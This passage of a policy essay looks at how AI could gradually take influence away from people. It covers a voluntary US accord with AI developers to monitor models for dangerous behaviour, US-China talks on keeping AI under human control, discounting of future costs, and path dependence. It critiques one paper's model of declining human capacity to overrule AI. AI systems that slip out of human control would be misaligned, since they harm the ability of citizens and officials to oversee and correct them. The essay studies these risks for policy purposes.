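The United States has more direct power over most of the leading developers but has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page long. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour and to have an internal team check that the monitoring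 works. They also agreed to hire outside auditors and to have independent board members review the results.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding", and does not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. Most of its commitments had not yet taken effect in early December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

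The American government could do more. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. No government has comparable power over the world's emissions, so the American case is better described as a government declining to use its authority than as a lack of authority. The practical result is similar while that policy lasts, but an election or a serious accident could change the policy much faster than countries could create a new international body.

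International authority over AI is as weak as it is over climate change. In September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. If AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, the channel could help Washington persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But its value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* explains.

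The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the governments had not yet settled the details of the channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

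That is the part of the talks most relevant to gradual disempowerment, because a government that needs human soldiers has to consider whether they will obey. It would be a considerable safeguard if both countries wrote it into binding rules and could check each other's compliance. As reported, it is an understanding between two leaders that covers major military actions but not police forces or civilian government. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel lets anyone overrule either country.

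### Does concentrated supply make AI easier to govern?

AI should arguably be easier to govern than emissions. Billions of people burn fuel, but only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need large numbers of specialised chips, which officials can count and inspect. The Just Security essay compares regulating these chips to licensing laboratories that handle dangerous biological or nuclear materials. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which shows that a government can control access to them when it wants to.

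The same essay is more sceptical about a world agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Nuclear energy involves particular materials and well-defined processes, whereas "AI" covers a vast range of uses. Countries also negotiated the nuclear agency while the effects of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings were still fresh, and AI has caused nothing comparable. More broadly, the essay argues that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so. The American record since September largely supports this, because the government that could do the most to restrain the leading developers has asked them to police themselves.

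These obstacles are political and leave the argument about supply mostly intact for the development of new models. If the American and Chinese governments decided to slow the most advanced training, they would have far fewer companies to supervise than a climate regulator has sources of emissions. The argument is much weaker for delegation. Slowing development does not stop an employer from using models that already exist, and a chip inspector cannot tell whether a tax office has kept enough trained staff to question its software.

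Using AI requires chips, so a tax on computing power might discourage delegation everywhere at once, but it would be poorly targeted because computing power is a poor guide to lost influence. In climate policy, a government can tax coal, oil and gas where companies extract or import them and so reach every driver and household through the price. This works because the carbon in a fuel determines how much carbon dioxide it releases. With AI, a film studio might use an enormous amount of computing power to generate special effects, while a crude program for scoring benefit claims can run on an office computer, so the tax would fall mainly on the studio.

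Protecting human influence in everyday decisions therefore depends more on the authorities that already supervise hospitals, banks, courts and public agencies. Schiff describes the American approach to AI as decentralised, with separate rules for each sector, and notes that such arrangements can adapt more easily to particular needs and may be less vulnerable to a single failure or to capture by the industry. But no regulator is responsible for the combined effect. A banking regulator might reasonably approve automated lending, and a health regulator automated diagnosis, without either considering how many important decisions people still make.

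Countries have more reason to act alone on structural AI risk than on climate change. Most of the benefit of cutting a country's emissions goes to people elsewhere, but its own citizens get most of the benefit of keeping its courts and ministries dependent on human judgement. A government can require human judges without a treaty, though competition would make it much harder to preserve human work at an exporter whose foreign rivals had automated theirs.

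## Why governments put off costs that pay off later

A country that could protect human judgement in its own courts and ministries may still put off doing so. The fourth feature of a super wicked problem is that policy discounts the future irrationally, and safeguards for human influence seem especially vulnerable to this discounting. If a tax office trains assessors to do work its software already does well, it has to pay them this year, while the benefit is that some later government could still switch the software off. Accepting a cost now for a larger social benefit later is called policy investment, and democracies often find it difficult.

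### Changing one's mind when the bill arrives

Suppose a project costs 6 next year and brings a benefit of 10 the year after. Someone who counts everything in the future at half its value, however distant, sees a cost of 3 and a benefit of 5, so she plans to go ahead. A year later, the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit still counts at half. The project now looks worth 5 − 6 = −1, so she cancels it, although nothing about it has changed. Economists call this a time-inconsistent preference.

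Discounting at a constant rate does not cause such reversals. If she marked down future values by 10 per cent a year, the project would look worth about 2.8 today and 3.1 next year. A constant rate changes how valuable the project looks from a distance but never whether it is worth doing. The reversal happens because she discounts steeply between now and next year and not at all after that. Levin and colleagues give the example of a smoker, for whom the choice between a cigarette now and one tomorrow is much bigger than the choice between one in a year and one in a year and a day. *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), by the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, cites substantial evidence that individuals discount in this uneven way.

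People who expect to change their minds can take precautions. Levin and colleagues describe a reformed smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, when she knows her cravings will be too strong for her to trust herself. In the numerical example, any penalty greater than 1 for cancelling the project would have the same effect, because cancelling would then be worse than going ahead. The decision-maker would accept that penalty today, while she still wants the project.

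A society finds it harder to bind itself than a smoker who can ask someone to hide her cigarettes, because it has no outsider to enforce its decision. A parliament can usually repeal its own commitments, so something must make repeal difficult, such as a constitutional rule or a group of voters who would lose from repeal. Unlike the smoker, who restrains only herself, a government also restrains its successors and citizens who had no say in the decision.

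Delay on AI is less clearly irrational than delay on climate. Levin and colleagues judge climate policy against the scientific evidence, which works only where the science is settled. Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether gradual disempowerment will happen at all, so a government that does nothing about disempowerment is not defying a scientific consensus.

Disagreement does not always justify waiting, though. Suppose keeping trained assessors costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20 if the tax office came to depend on software it could not control. Keeping them is worth the cost if the chance of such dependence is above 5 per cent, so an expert who put the chance at 10 per cent and another who put it at 60 should both support it.

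For AI, it therefore makes more sense to call a government irrational if it rejects a precaution that its own beliefs justify, or if it has learned nothing new but abandons a precaution when it has to bear the cost. The European Union's postponement of its rules on high-risk AI somewhat resembles the second case, but the delay alone does not show that the Union acted irrationally. Postponing a rule can be sensible if companies do not yet have the technical standards they need to comply with it.

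### What voters reward

Politicians can put off worthwhile projects even when they are not impatient. A government with an even chance of losing office before the benefit arrives might expect credit for only half of it, so the same project would again look worth 5 − 6 = −1. Voters could correct this by rewarding governments for useful work that has not yet paid off. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined whether American voters do this.

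They compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. Relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood defences and earthquake planning. The analysis allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions at each election, so the results depend on how a county's vote changed when federal spending there changed.

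Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained almost 0.8 percentage points of the vote, or about one extra vote for each $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was a much better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 over time. The estimates are imprecise, and the standard error for the first figure is consistent with anything from about $2 to $13. Further spending might also achieve less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. But even the low end of that range would more than cover the cost. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

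Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was collective help such as clearing debris. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect on the vote as relief over the previous three years, and voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term. These results do not point to simple impatience, although Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic. Individuals received just 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward prevention that also paid them something directly.

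Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not want prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities of Americans supported spending more on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes, and preferred it to relief. Respondents also favoured candidates who spent money on it. Survey respondents do not have to pay for what they support, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. The researchers suggest that voters hear much more about relief, which follows a newsworthy disaster, and that politicians underestimate how much the public cares about prevention.

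Both findings could be right, because people think about prevention when they answer a survey about it or vote on a ballot measure to fund it, but usually not when they vote for president. Hurricane Katrina also briefly drew people's attention to prevention. Experts had called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but the state took large-scale action only after the hurricane flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 per cent of California voters approved a measure to spend $4.1 billion on flood control. The measure passed easily even in Los Angeles County, which most of the money would not directly protect.

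Interest in flood protection soon faded in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named flood protection as their top concern. The questions were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### Doubting that the benefit will arrive

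Jacobs and Matthews studied why people support a policy less when its benefits are further away. In an experiment published as *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), they asked Americans in 2008 about a reform of Social Security, the public pension programme. The reform would raise taxes and trim benefits modestly now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some respondents read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, and others that it would come in 40. Support was nearly 20 per cent higher among those who read the five-year version, according to the researchers' summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013).

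Jacobs and Matthews found more evidence that respondents doubted the benefits would ever arrive than that they cared less about the distant future or paid less attention to it. When the researchers assured some people that the government could easily carry out the reform, the timing of the benefits made less difference. Timing mattered only to people who had little trust in government. The researchers found little evidence that people rejected the 40-year version because they were impatient or expected to be dead by then.

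Such doubts are reasonable. A 40-year plan depends on more forecasts than a five-year plan, and more elections will give politicians a chance to abandon it. A later government may also be tempted to spend pension savings on something else.

Doubt can lead people to reject the same project even if they are not impatient. If they value the future fully but see only a 50 per cent chance of receiving the benefit of 10, they expect a return of 5 for a cost of 6. They reject the project from the start, whereas the person with time-inconsistent preferences approves it and backs out later. Warning doubters that the problem is serious may achieve little, since they may already accept this. If a more reliable arrangement raised the chance of success to 70 per cent, the project would be worth 7 − 6 = 1 to them.

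In follow-up studies, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the money went into a trust fund reserved by law for that purpose. They also preferred to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. Making a policy hard to reverse might therefore help win support for it, as well as restrain politicians who would otherwise change their minds.

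The main experiment tested one hypothetical reform of a familiar programme, and trust has not had the same effect in every later experiment. But it seems especially natural to doubt proposals for preserving human influence. For example, a government might ask people to accept slower public services so that officials could still overrule AI systems in 2045. Anyone who believed governments were becoming less responsive to citizens would have good reason to expect a later government to dismiss those officials anyway.

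### When governments do invest

Governments sometimes accept immediate costs for distant benefits. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, identifies three conditions for doing so and tests them on pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. A government must be electorally safe enough to survive voters' reaction to the immediate cost. It must expect the policy to bring a worthwhile long-term return, which is difficult when the effects are complex. It also needs the institutional capacity to make a long-term bargain when interest groups would rather gain at one another's expense.

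The American pension reform of 1983 met these conditions unusually well. Social Security was months away from being unable to pay full benefits on time, so voters could see why the government had to act. A commission with members from both parties helped them reach a deal, which made it harder for either to blame the other for the tax rises and benefit cuts. Government actuaries could estimate the effect of each measure decades ahead. Workers, employers and pensioners all bore some of the cost, and any group that tried to avoid its share risked undoing the whole agreement.

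Congress also raised the normal retirement age from 65 to 67, but the change did not start to affect new pensioners until around 2000. Putting off a cost can therefore make a policy easier to pass. Later politicians may cancel the policy before the cost arrives, but in this case they let the increase take effect.

The slow loss of human influence would not give a government such an obvious occasion to act. Scandals over automated systems draw attention to systems that make mistakes. The Dutch government, for example, resigned in 2021 after its tax authority, which had relied partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. A system that is nearly always right may attract no attention while officials gradually lose the ability to question it, and gradual disempowerment is closer to this case.

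A minister who paid to keep those officials in practice would have little to show voters at the next election, and an opponent could call the expense wasteful. Some safeguards, however, help people immediately. A rule requiring hospitals to train doctors to work without AI would help trainees straight away, and any patients treated during a system failure. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that a government would get credit more easily for that kind of policy than for one that only made the distant future safer.

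The return on preserving human influence is also much harder to estimate than the return on a pension reform. An actuary can calculate when a pension fund will run out of money, but researchers have no agreed measure of how much influence people have lost. A finance ministry could work out what 500 extra tax assessors would cost, but their value would depend on how quickly AI improved, whether the software ever needed replacing, and what would have happened without them.

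Interest groups would complicate any bargain. Companies that save money by automating could oppose a tax to pay for human training. A trade union might accept generous redundancy payments for its current members, even if that left nobody to train new workers. Either group would gain now, while people who might later need the lost skills would be worse off. Delay could also make a bargain harder to reach, because a government that had handed more of its work to AI might have fewer officials able to design or enforce one.

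### Can short-sighted policy cause disempowerment?

Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that once governments used AGI, short-sighted policy would be the main cause of people's loss of influence, rather than just a reason for failing to prevent it.

The process begins with AI systems that choose which information people see and favour whatever holds people's attention. Sudden, emotional events draw attention away from slower problems, and governments move money and staff to the most visible crisis. Experts who work on prevention are repeatedly interrupted or reassigned, and many leave. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside an automated recommendation, so agencies delegate more decisions. Their remaining staff then get less practice and find it harder to challenge the recommendations, so agencies delegate even more.

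Eventually, rebuilding the lost expertise would cost more than any agency was willing to spend. Long after public values had changed, the systems might still be pursuing priorities that people had set in 2026. As in Kulveit and colleagues' account, elections would continue but matter less, and nobody would have to plan this outcome. Each agency would be making a sensible choice given its budget and the pressure to respond quickly.

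Healy and Malhotra's work supports a small part of this argument, since it shows that politicians already have more reason to respond to disasters than to prevent them. Sahoo tries to support the rest with a mathematical model. Human capacity, *C*, is an institution's ability to challenge and change what an AI system recommends. From one year to the next it changes as follows:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − *δD* − *α*),

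where *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI and *δ* is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity. The last term, *α*, is the loss from disuse and applies only when people leave their capacity unused. The baseline values are 0.08 for *δ* and 0.09 for *α*. An agency that delegated everything and left its experts idle would lose 17 per cent of its capacity each year, and half of it in less than four years.

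The equation has no term for recovery. If the agency took back every decision and put its experts back to work, capacity would stop falling but would never rise again, however much training they received. Sahoo reports that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years with the baseline values, 8 to 12 years with faster decline, and 40 to 50 years with slower decline. Sahoo considers the result robust because all three versions reach the same endpoint, but the equation rules out recovery in all of them. In Battu's model, capacity can decay but can also grow through practice, and with the illustrative values it can recover from all but very low levels. Sahoo also claims that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, but this equation cannot produce that result.

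The evidence for the rates of decline is weak too. Sahoo claims that unpractised cognitive skills fade by 10 to 20 per cent a month, citing a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

Sahoo's case study of the American budget has a more obvious error. It reports that federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. Those percentages are impossible, because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year. Even if the dollar figures are right, most of the period came before governments could have used the kind of AI the paper discusses. The figures might show that governments neglected prevention after a financial crisis, but not that AI caused the neglect or that officials could no longer reverse it.

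The argument is still a useful hypothesis, and the proposed remedies do not depend on the model's dates. Sahoo suggests requiring a supermajority to change prevention budgets. Sahoo also suggests reserving some important decisions for people, even when AI would be faster, to keep them in practice, and admits that this would be less efficient. Sahoo warns that a right to challenge automated decisions could falsely reassure people if AI systems reviewed the challenges and almost none succeeded.

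### A commissioner for future generations

Some countries have tried to give future generations a permanent representative in government. The Oxford Martin School's *Seeing the wood for the trees* describes two broad ways to counter short-term thinking: limiting officials' choices by law and giving them better information about the future. A commissioner for future generations does a little of both.

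A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner who advises these bodies, reviews their work and publishes recommendations. The bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot overrule them.

In 2019 the Welsh government rejected a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. A planning inspector had recommended building it, and the commissioner had opposed it. The first minister cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so the commissioner may have influenced the decision, but the government might have rejected the road anyway. This one contested case is weak evidence that the office makes policy more far-sighted.

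Similar offices have not lasted well elsewhere. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001, did not replace its first commissioner when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. Hungary elected a commissioner in 2008 but ended the office's independence in 2012 by merging it into the general ombudsman's office.

A commissioner could still help with two of Jacobs's obstacles. If the office asked every ministry how it would operate without its AI systems and published the answers each year, voters would hear about lost skills before a crisis, and ministers would have better information about those losses. The office would not provide money to keep human staff or stop a government from ignoring its findings. It would also need supporters, because future generations cannot vote to keep it.

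## How small early decisions become hard to reverse

A government can easily close a commissioner's office that few voters would miss, but it would struggle to take a pension away from millions of people. Yet large programmes often start small, and a decision that attracts little attention at the time can limit what governments can do decades later. This is path dependence, an idea social scientists developed to explain why societies keep technologies and institutions when better ones seem to be available.

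### Four processes

Levin and colleagues describe four processes that can make a choice last, drawing on a review by the political scientist Scott Page. They illustrate three of these processes with the QWERTY keyboard.

Lock-in here means that a choice is durable from the start. A manufacturer that has just paid for a factory to make QWERTY typewriters would lose money by changing the layout a month later. Rules for changing the law can have the same effect. The American separation of powers makes laws hard to pass and just as hard to repeal. A Canadian government with a parliamentary majority can change course much more easily, as Canada did when it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2011.

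A choice is self-reinforcing if it becomes harder to reverse over time. Every year more typists learn QWERTY, so switching to a new layout would waste more training. Habits can similarly become harder to change when people come to see something they first did for convenience as the proper way to do it.

Increasing returns means the benefits of a choice grow over time. A typewriter company earns more from QWERTY as the market for QWERTY machines expands. Levin and colleagues call this the mirror image of self-reinforcement, and the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a typist's training makes QWERTY both more useful to her and harder to abandon.

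Positive feedback occurs when outsiders join and their joining strengthens the position of the first supporters. The QWERTY keyboard is also an example, since each office that buys QWERTY machines gives trained typists another possible employer. Increasing returns do not guarantee positive feedback. For example, the members of a generous pension scheme might gain more from it every year and still oppose admitting others, because they fear that newcomers would reduce their benefits.

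In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) uses "lock-in" to mean the stage at which one choice has become better than any other because enough people have already made it. Most economists use the word in roughly this way. A constitutional clause that nobody likes can have lock-in in Levin and colleagues' sense, but not in Page's.

### A model of two technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1989) showed how a few early choices can decide which technology a whole market uses. He imagined two new technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Half of the potential adopters prefer A and half prefer B. They enter the market one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Nobody can predict the order in which they will arrive.

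Suppose that everyone values their preferred technology by 4 units more than the other, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* people have chosen B, a newcomer faces these values:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer who prefers A | *a* + 4 | *b* |
| Newcomer who prefers B | *a* | *b* + 4 |

If A has eight adopters and B has three, a newcomer who prefers B would get 8 units from A and 7 from B, so she chooses A. That increases A's lead from 5 to 6, and everyone after her chooses A too. The same happens whenever either technology gets 5 ahead. If the lead is exactly 4, someone who prefers the trailing technology would value both equally, and she is assumed to follow her own preference.

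Until one technology is 5 ahead, the next newcomer is equally likely to prefer either, so A's lead is as likely to grow by one as to shrink by one. A's chance of winning is therefore the average of what it would be with a lead one larger and a lead one smaller. This means that the chance rises in equal steps, from 0 when A is 5 behind to 1 when it is 5 ahead. If A leads by *d*, its chance of winning is

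(*d* + 5) / 10.

If the two technologies start tied, each wins half the time, after an average of 25 newcomers. A head start of 3 raises A's chance to (3 + 5)/10, or 80 per cent. Neither technology is better in this example, so the winner depends entirely on who happened to arrive early.

A government that wanted B to win would do best to act early. At a tie, it could persuade a newcomer who prefers A to choose B by paying her just over 4 units. B's chance of winning would then rise to 60 per cent instead of falling to 40 per cent. Once A has won, the government would have to pay every newcomer enough to make up for A's lead, including those who would have chosen B at the start.

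| A's lead | Payment to a newcomer who prefers B | Payment to a newcomer who prefers A | Average total cost of cutting the lead to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | just over 9 | about 5 |
| 10 | 6 | just over 14 | about 45 |
| 50 | 46 | just over 54 | about 1,265 |

The total cost grows roughly with the square of the lead. Even spending 1,265 units would only reopen the contest, giving B a 10 per cent chance of winning without further help. A smaller offer of 40 units per person would change nobody's mind when A led by 50. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the paper, Arthur (1983) advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the start.

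The result depends on several assumptions. People can't wait to see which technology does better, and they don't care what later adopters will choose. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract the first users. The benefits of popularity also grow without limit. If earlier adopters could add at most 3 units to a technology's value, they could not outweigh a preference worth 4 units, and A and B would share the market indefinitely.

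The example also assumes that the two preferences are equally common. If 60 per cent of newcomers preferred A, it would win from a tie 88 per cent of the time, more often than it does with a head start of 3 in an evenly divided population. If only 40 per cent preferred A, a head start of 3 would give it only a 43 per cent chance. Early support helps a great deal when people are evenly divided, but it may not be enough when most newcomers prefer the other option.

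### When early choices do not last

Success can also provoke opposition. Page illustrates the difference with an urn containing one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball was maroon, the chance of drawing maroon next rises from a half to two-thirds, and the urn may eventually settle at almost any mix of colours. If the person instead adds a ball of the opposite colour, drawing maroon first lowers the chance of drawing it next to one-third, and the mix always moves back towards half and half, whatever the early draws were.

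Page suggests that if one group of voters wants market solutions and another wants government agencies, each victory for one side may lead the other to organise more effectively. A new policy may therefore create opponents as well as supporters, and whether it lasts depends partly on which group grows faster.

Page also argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. In his example, QWERTY keyboards and VHS video recorders both became more valuable as more people bought them, but the spread of one did not make the other less attractive, so a household could end up with both. Rival keyboards do make each other less attractive, because someone who owns one typewriter has little use for a second, and a typist gains less from learning a layout that few offices use. Page therefore thinks that path dependence comes mainly from one choice shutting out others,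 and that increasing returns make the effect stronger.

A government programme can shut out alternatives by using up money, land or political attention. If a city spends its transport budget on a motorway, it may have nothing left for a railway. A programme that leaves the alternatives as affordable and popular as before may grow for years without becoming harder to replace.

### American health insurance

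Levin and colleagues consider American health care one of the best-documented cases of path dependence in public policy. The United States is the only industrialised country that does not provide health care for all its citizens, although universal care has often had widespread support. Levin and colleagues trace this partly to a decision in the 1930s to exempt prepaid hospital plans from tax. Members paid a regular fee to these plans, which became Blue Cross, and the plans covered their hospital bills.

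The exemption was locked in because it immediately benefited a small group who would have objected if the government had withdrawn it. The arrangement then became self-reinforcing as employers, hospitals and doctors learned how to run a complicated private system, because moving to a different one would have wasted what they had learned.

Colleges began to train accountants and other staff for the private system. Insurers could hire people who already knew the work, which lowered their costs and gave them increasing returns. As the insurers expanded, more people's jobs depended on private insurance.

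Employees who had no insurance saw what their insured colleagues received and asked for the same. Blue Cross had 600,000 members in 1937, about 6 million in 1940 and more than 15 million in 1945. This was positive feedback, because each new group of members gave the existing ones more allies. Insured workers, employers, hospitals and insurers formed a growing coalition that favoured private insurance over a public system. Nobody had planned this in the 1930s, and Levin and colleagues call it "accidental logic", a term they borrow from Carolyn Tuohy, who studies health policy.

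The tax exemption was one cause. Page, who draws on the same history by Jacob Hacker, emphasises another, the wage controls of the Second World War. The government stopped firms from raising wages but let them improve benefits, so firms short of workers offered health insurance. Trade unions and workers' expectations then led more employers to offer it. As the system came to serve firms, it became worse at serving people who wanted to buy their own insurance.

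Wage controls may explain much of Blue Cross's later growth, but not its early success, because it had already grown tenfold before the United States entered the war. In 1945, it still covered only about one American in nine, and a different wartime policy might have left private insurance too small to obstruct a public system.

Canada also had Blue Cross and other private plans by the 1940s, but its governments introduced public hospital insurance in the late 1950s and public insurance for doctors' bills about a decade later. Early private insurance was therefore not enough to prevent a public system. The American case is better evidence that a small policy can strengthen one side of a political dispute than that it can decide the outcome alone. Employers' plans in the United States largely left out older people and the poor, which helps explain why Congress created Medicare for older people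 and Medicaid for many of the poor in 1965.

### Reactors for the navy

Governments can also start such a process by buying things. For example, the American navy wanted nuclear reactors for its submarines, so the government used military contracts to support the light-water design, which cools the core with ordinary water.

Contractors made money from the light-water reactor design immediately, and the navy's staff learned how to build and operate it. The navy then favoured light-water firms when it awarded more contracts. By the time electricity companies wanted reactors, the design was well ahead of its competitors, and each new civilian order increased its lead. Levin and colleagues report that light-water reactors made up more than 80 per cent of American nuclear capacity by the mid-1980s.

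The navy could begin this without asking electricity companies to change anything or persuading Congress to choose a national reactor design. But it was buying reactors for submarines, where compactness is especially valuable, and a power station has much more room. A large early customer can therefore influence a market with quite different needs.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

In the early 1870s, Christopher Sholes found that his typewriter jammed when he arranged the keys alphabetically. According to Arthur's 1983 paper, he chose the QWERTY layout because it made the typing bars for most words come up from different directions. The Remington sewing-machine factory made about 1,000 of them. Employers bought the machines, teachers taught the layout, and most manufacturers that used other layouts disappeared.

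Later typewriters did not have the same jamming problem. In 1932 August Dvorak invented a layout that was reportedly 35 per cent faster, but few people adopted it. The economic historian Paul David, who made the case famous in 1985, repeated a claim that a typist who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard would recover the cost within about ten days, and concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". Few offices bought Dvorak keyboards because few typists knew the layout, which in turn gave typists little reason to learn it.

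The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They argued that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was weak and pointed to a 1956 government trial in which QWERTY typists who received extra practice improved at least as much as those who retrained on Dvorak. If that is right, offices kept QWERTY because switching was not worth the cost.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that writers on path dependence often conflate three claims. An early choice may last without doing harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life. It may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or people may stay with an inferior option even though they could know that a better one exists and that switching would be worth the cost. Only the third case shows an avoidable error in a market, and they think convincing examples are very hard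 to find.

Liebowitz and Margolis also question Arthur's assumptions. In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 units to its first adopter and technology B only 4, but B improves faster and becomes the better technology once more than 30 people use it. Each newcomer chooses A, so B never improves. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a company that owned B could pay the first users to try it and recover the money from later ones. People who expected B to become popular might also choose it from the start.

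Their account of video recorders shows that a head start can fail. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS recorders went on sale there in the summer of 1977 and outsold Betamax within months. The two formats were technically very similar, but VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape, and the first American VHS model could record for four hours. Betamax could then record for only two, which was too short for a football game.

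This is a strong objection to treating every durable standard as an accident, but much of the argument about policy still holds. Employers and insurers can defend an arrangement that benefits them even if it is inefficient for the country. A policy can also become hard to reverse without being a mistake, and Levin and colleagues want climate policies of this kind.

Politics also lacks some of the corrections that Liebowitz and Margolis expect in markets. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, applied increasing returns to political institutions and argued that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse. The people who would gain most from a new public health system, for example, may still be children, and nobody owns the system before it exists, so nobody can borrow against its future benefits to compensate the insurers it would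 replace.

Unlike typists, governments can require everyone to change at the same time. In 1967, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day. No driver could have made that change alone, even if many others also preferred the right. Switching is much easier when one authority controls the whole system and nobody loses a job or income because of it.

### Accidents that people recognised afterwards

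It can be hard to tell whether a result was path dependent, even in hindsight. In 1983 Arthur suggested that petrol cars gained a decisive lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better. He cited a 1970 NASA study which found that engineers could build a steam car engine that weighed about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. He thought steam might have been the better technology if it had received more early investment.

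Page thinks petrol would have won anyway. Electric cars sold better at first, but they needed a power supply that existed only in cities, and most Americans lived in the countryside. Petrol was easy to carry to a farm in a can. He writes that if history ran a million times, the petrol engine would probably win nearly every time. Neither view is easy to test, because history ran only once.

Researchers also tend to start with outcomes that lasted and work backwards to their origins. Suppose governments adopt 100 small policies and only five grow into large systems. A history of those five could explain how each one grew, but researchers couldn't use it to estimate the odds that a new policy would do the same. For that, they would also need to study the other 95, such as tax exemptions that parliaments repealed and government contracts that never led to a wider market.

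Levin and colleagues argue that policymakers could set off these processes deliberately. Arthur's model gives this argument some support, since an early payment improves B's chances even though nobody can predict the winner. But the government in that example knows exactly what each newcomer wants and how much each new user adds. The officials who exempted hospital plans from tax had no comparable information. They could see that the plans' members would benefit, but they could not have known that a war and a wage freeze would soon give employers a reason to sign up millions more.

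## Reasoning forward: the three questions for policy design

A government that tried to start such a process would be no better at foreseeing wars and wage freezes. Levin and colleagues think it can still plan, as long as the plan does not depend on predicting a single outcome. They build on *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000), in which Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber argued that social scientists should model their work on evolutionary biology instead of Newton's physics.

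Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but biologists cannot predict which species will live on an island in a million years, even if they can explain how a finch there evolved a thick beak. The outcome depends on droughts and mutations that have not happened yet. Politics is even harder to predict because people react to forecasts. Bernstein and his co-authors therefore proposed writing several scenarios, each tracing how one uncertain event could lead to another.

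Bernstein and colleagues used forward reasoning to understand what might happen. Levin and colleagues, who include Bernstein, turned it into a way of choosing policies, which they called "applied forward reasoning". A policymaker considers an intervention, works out how people might respond over several steps, and asks whether those responses could plausibly lead to the intended result.

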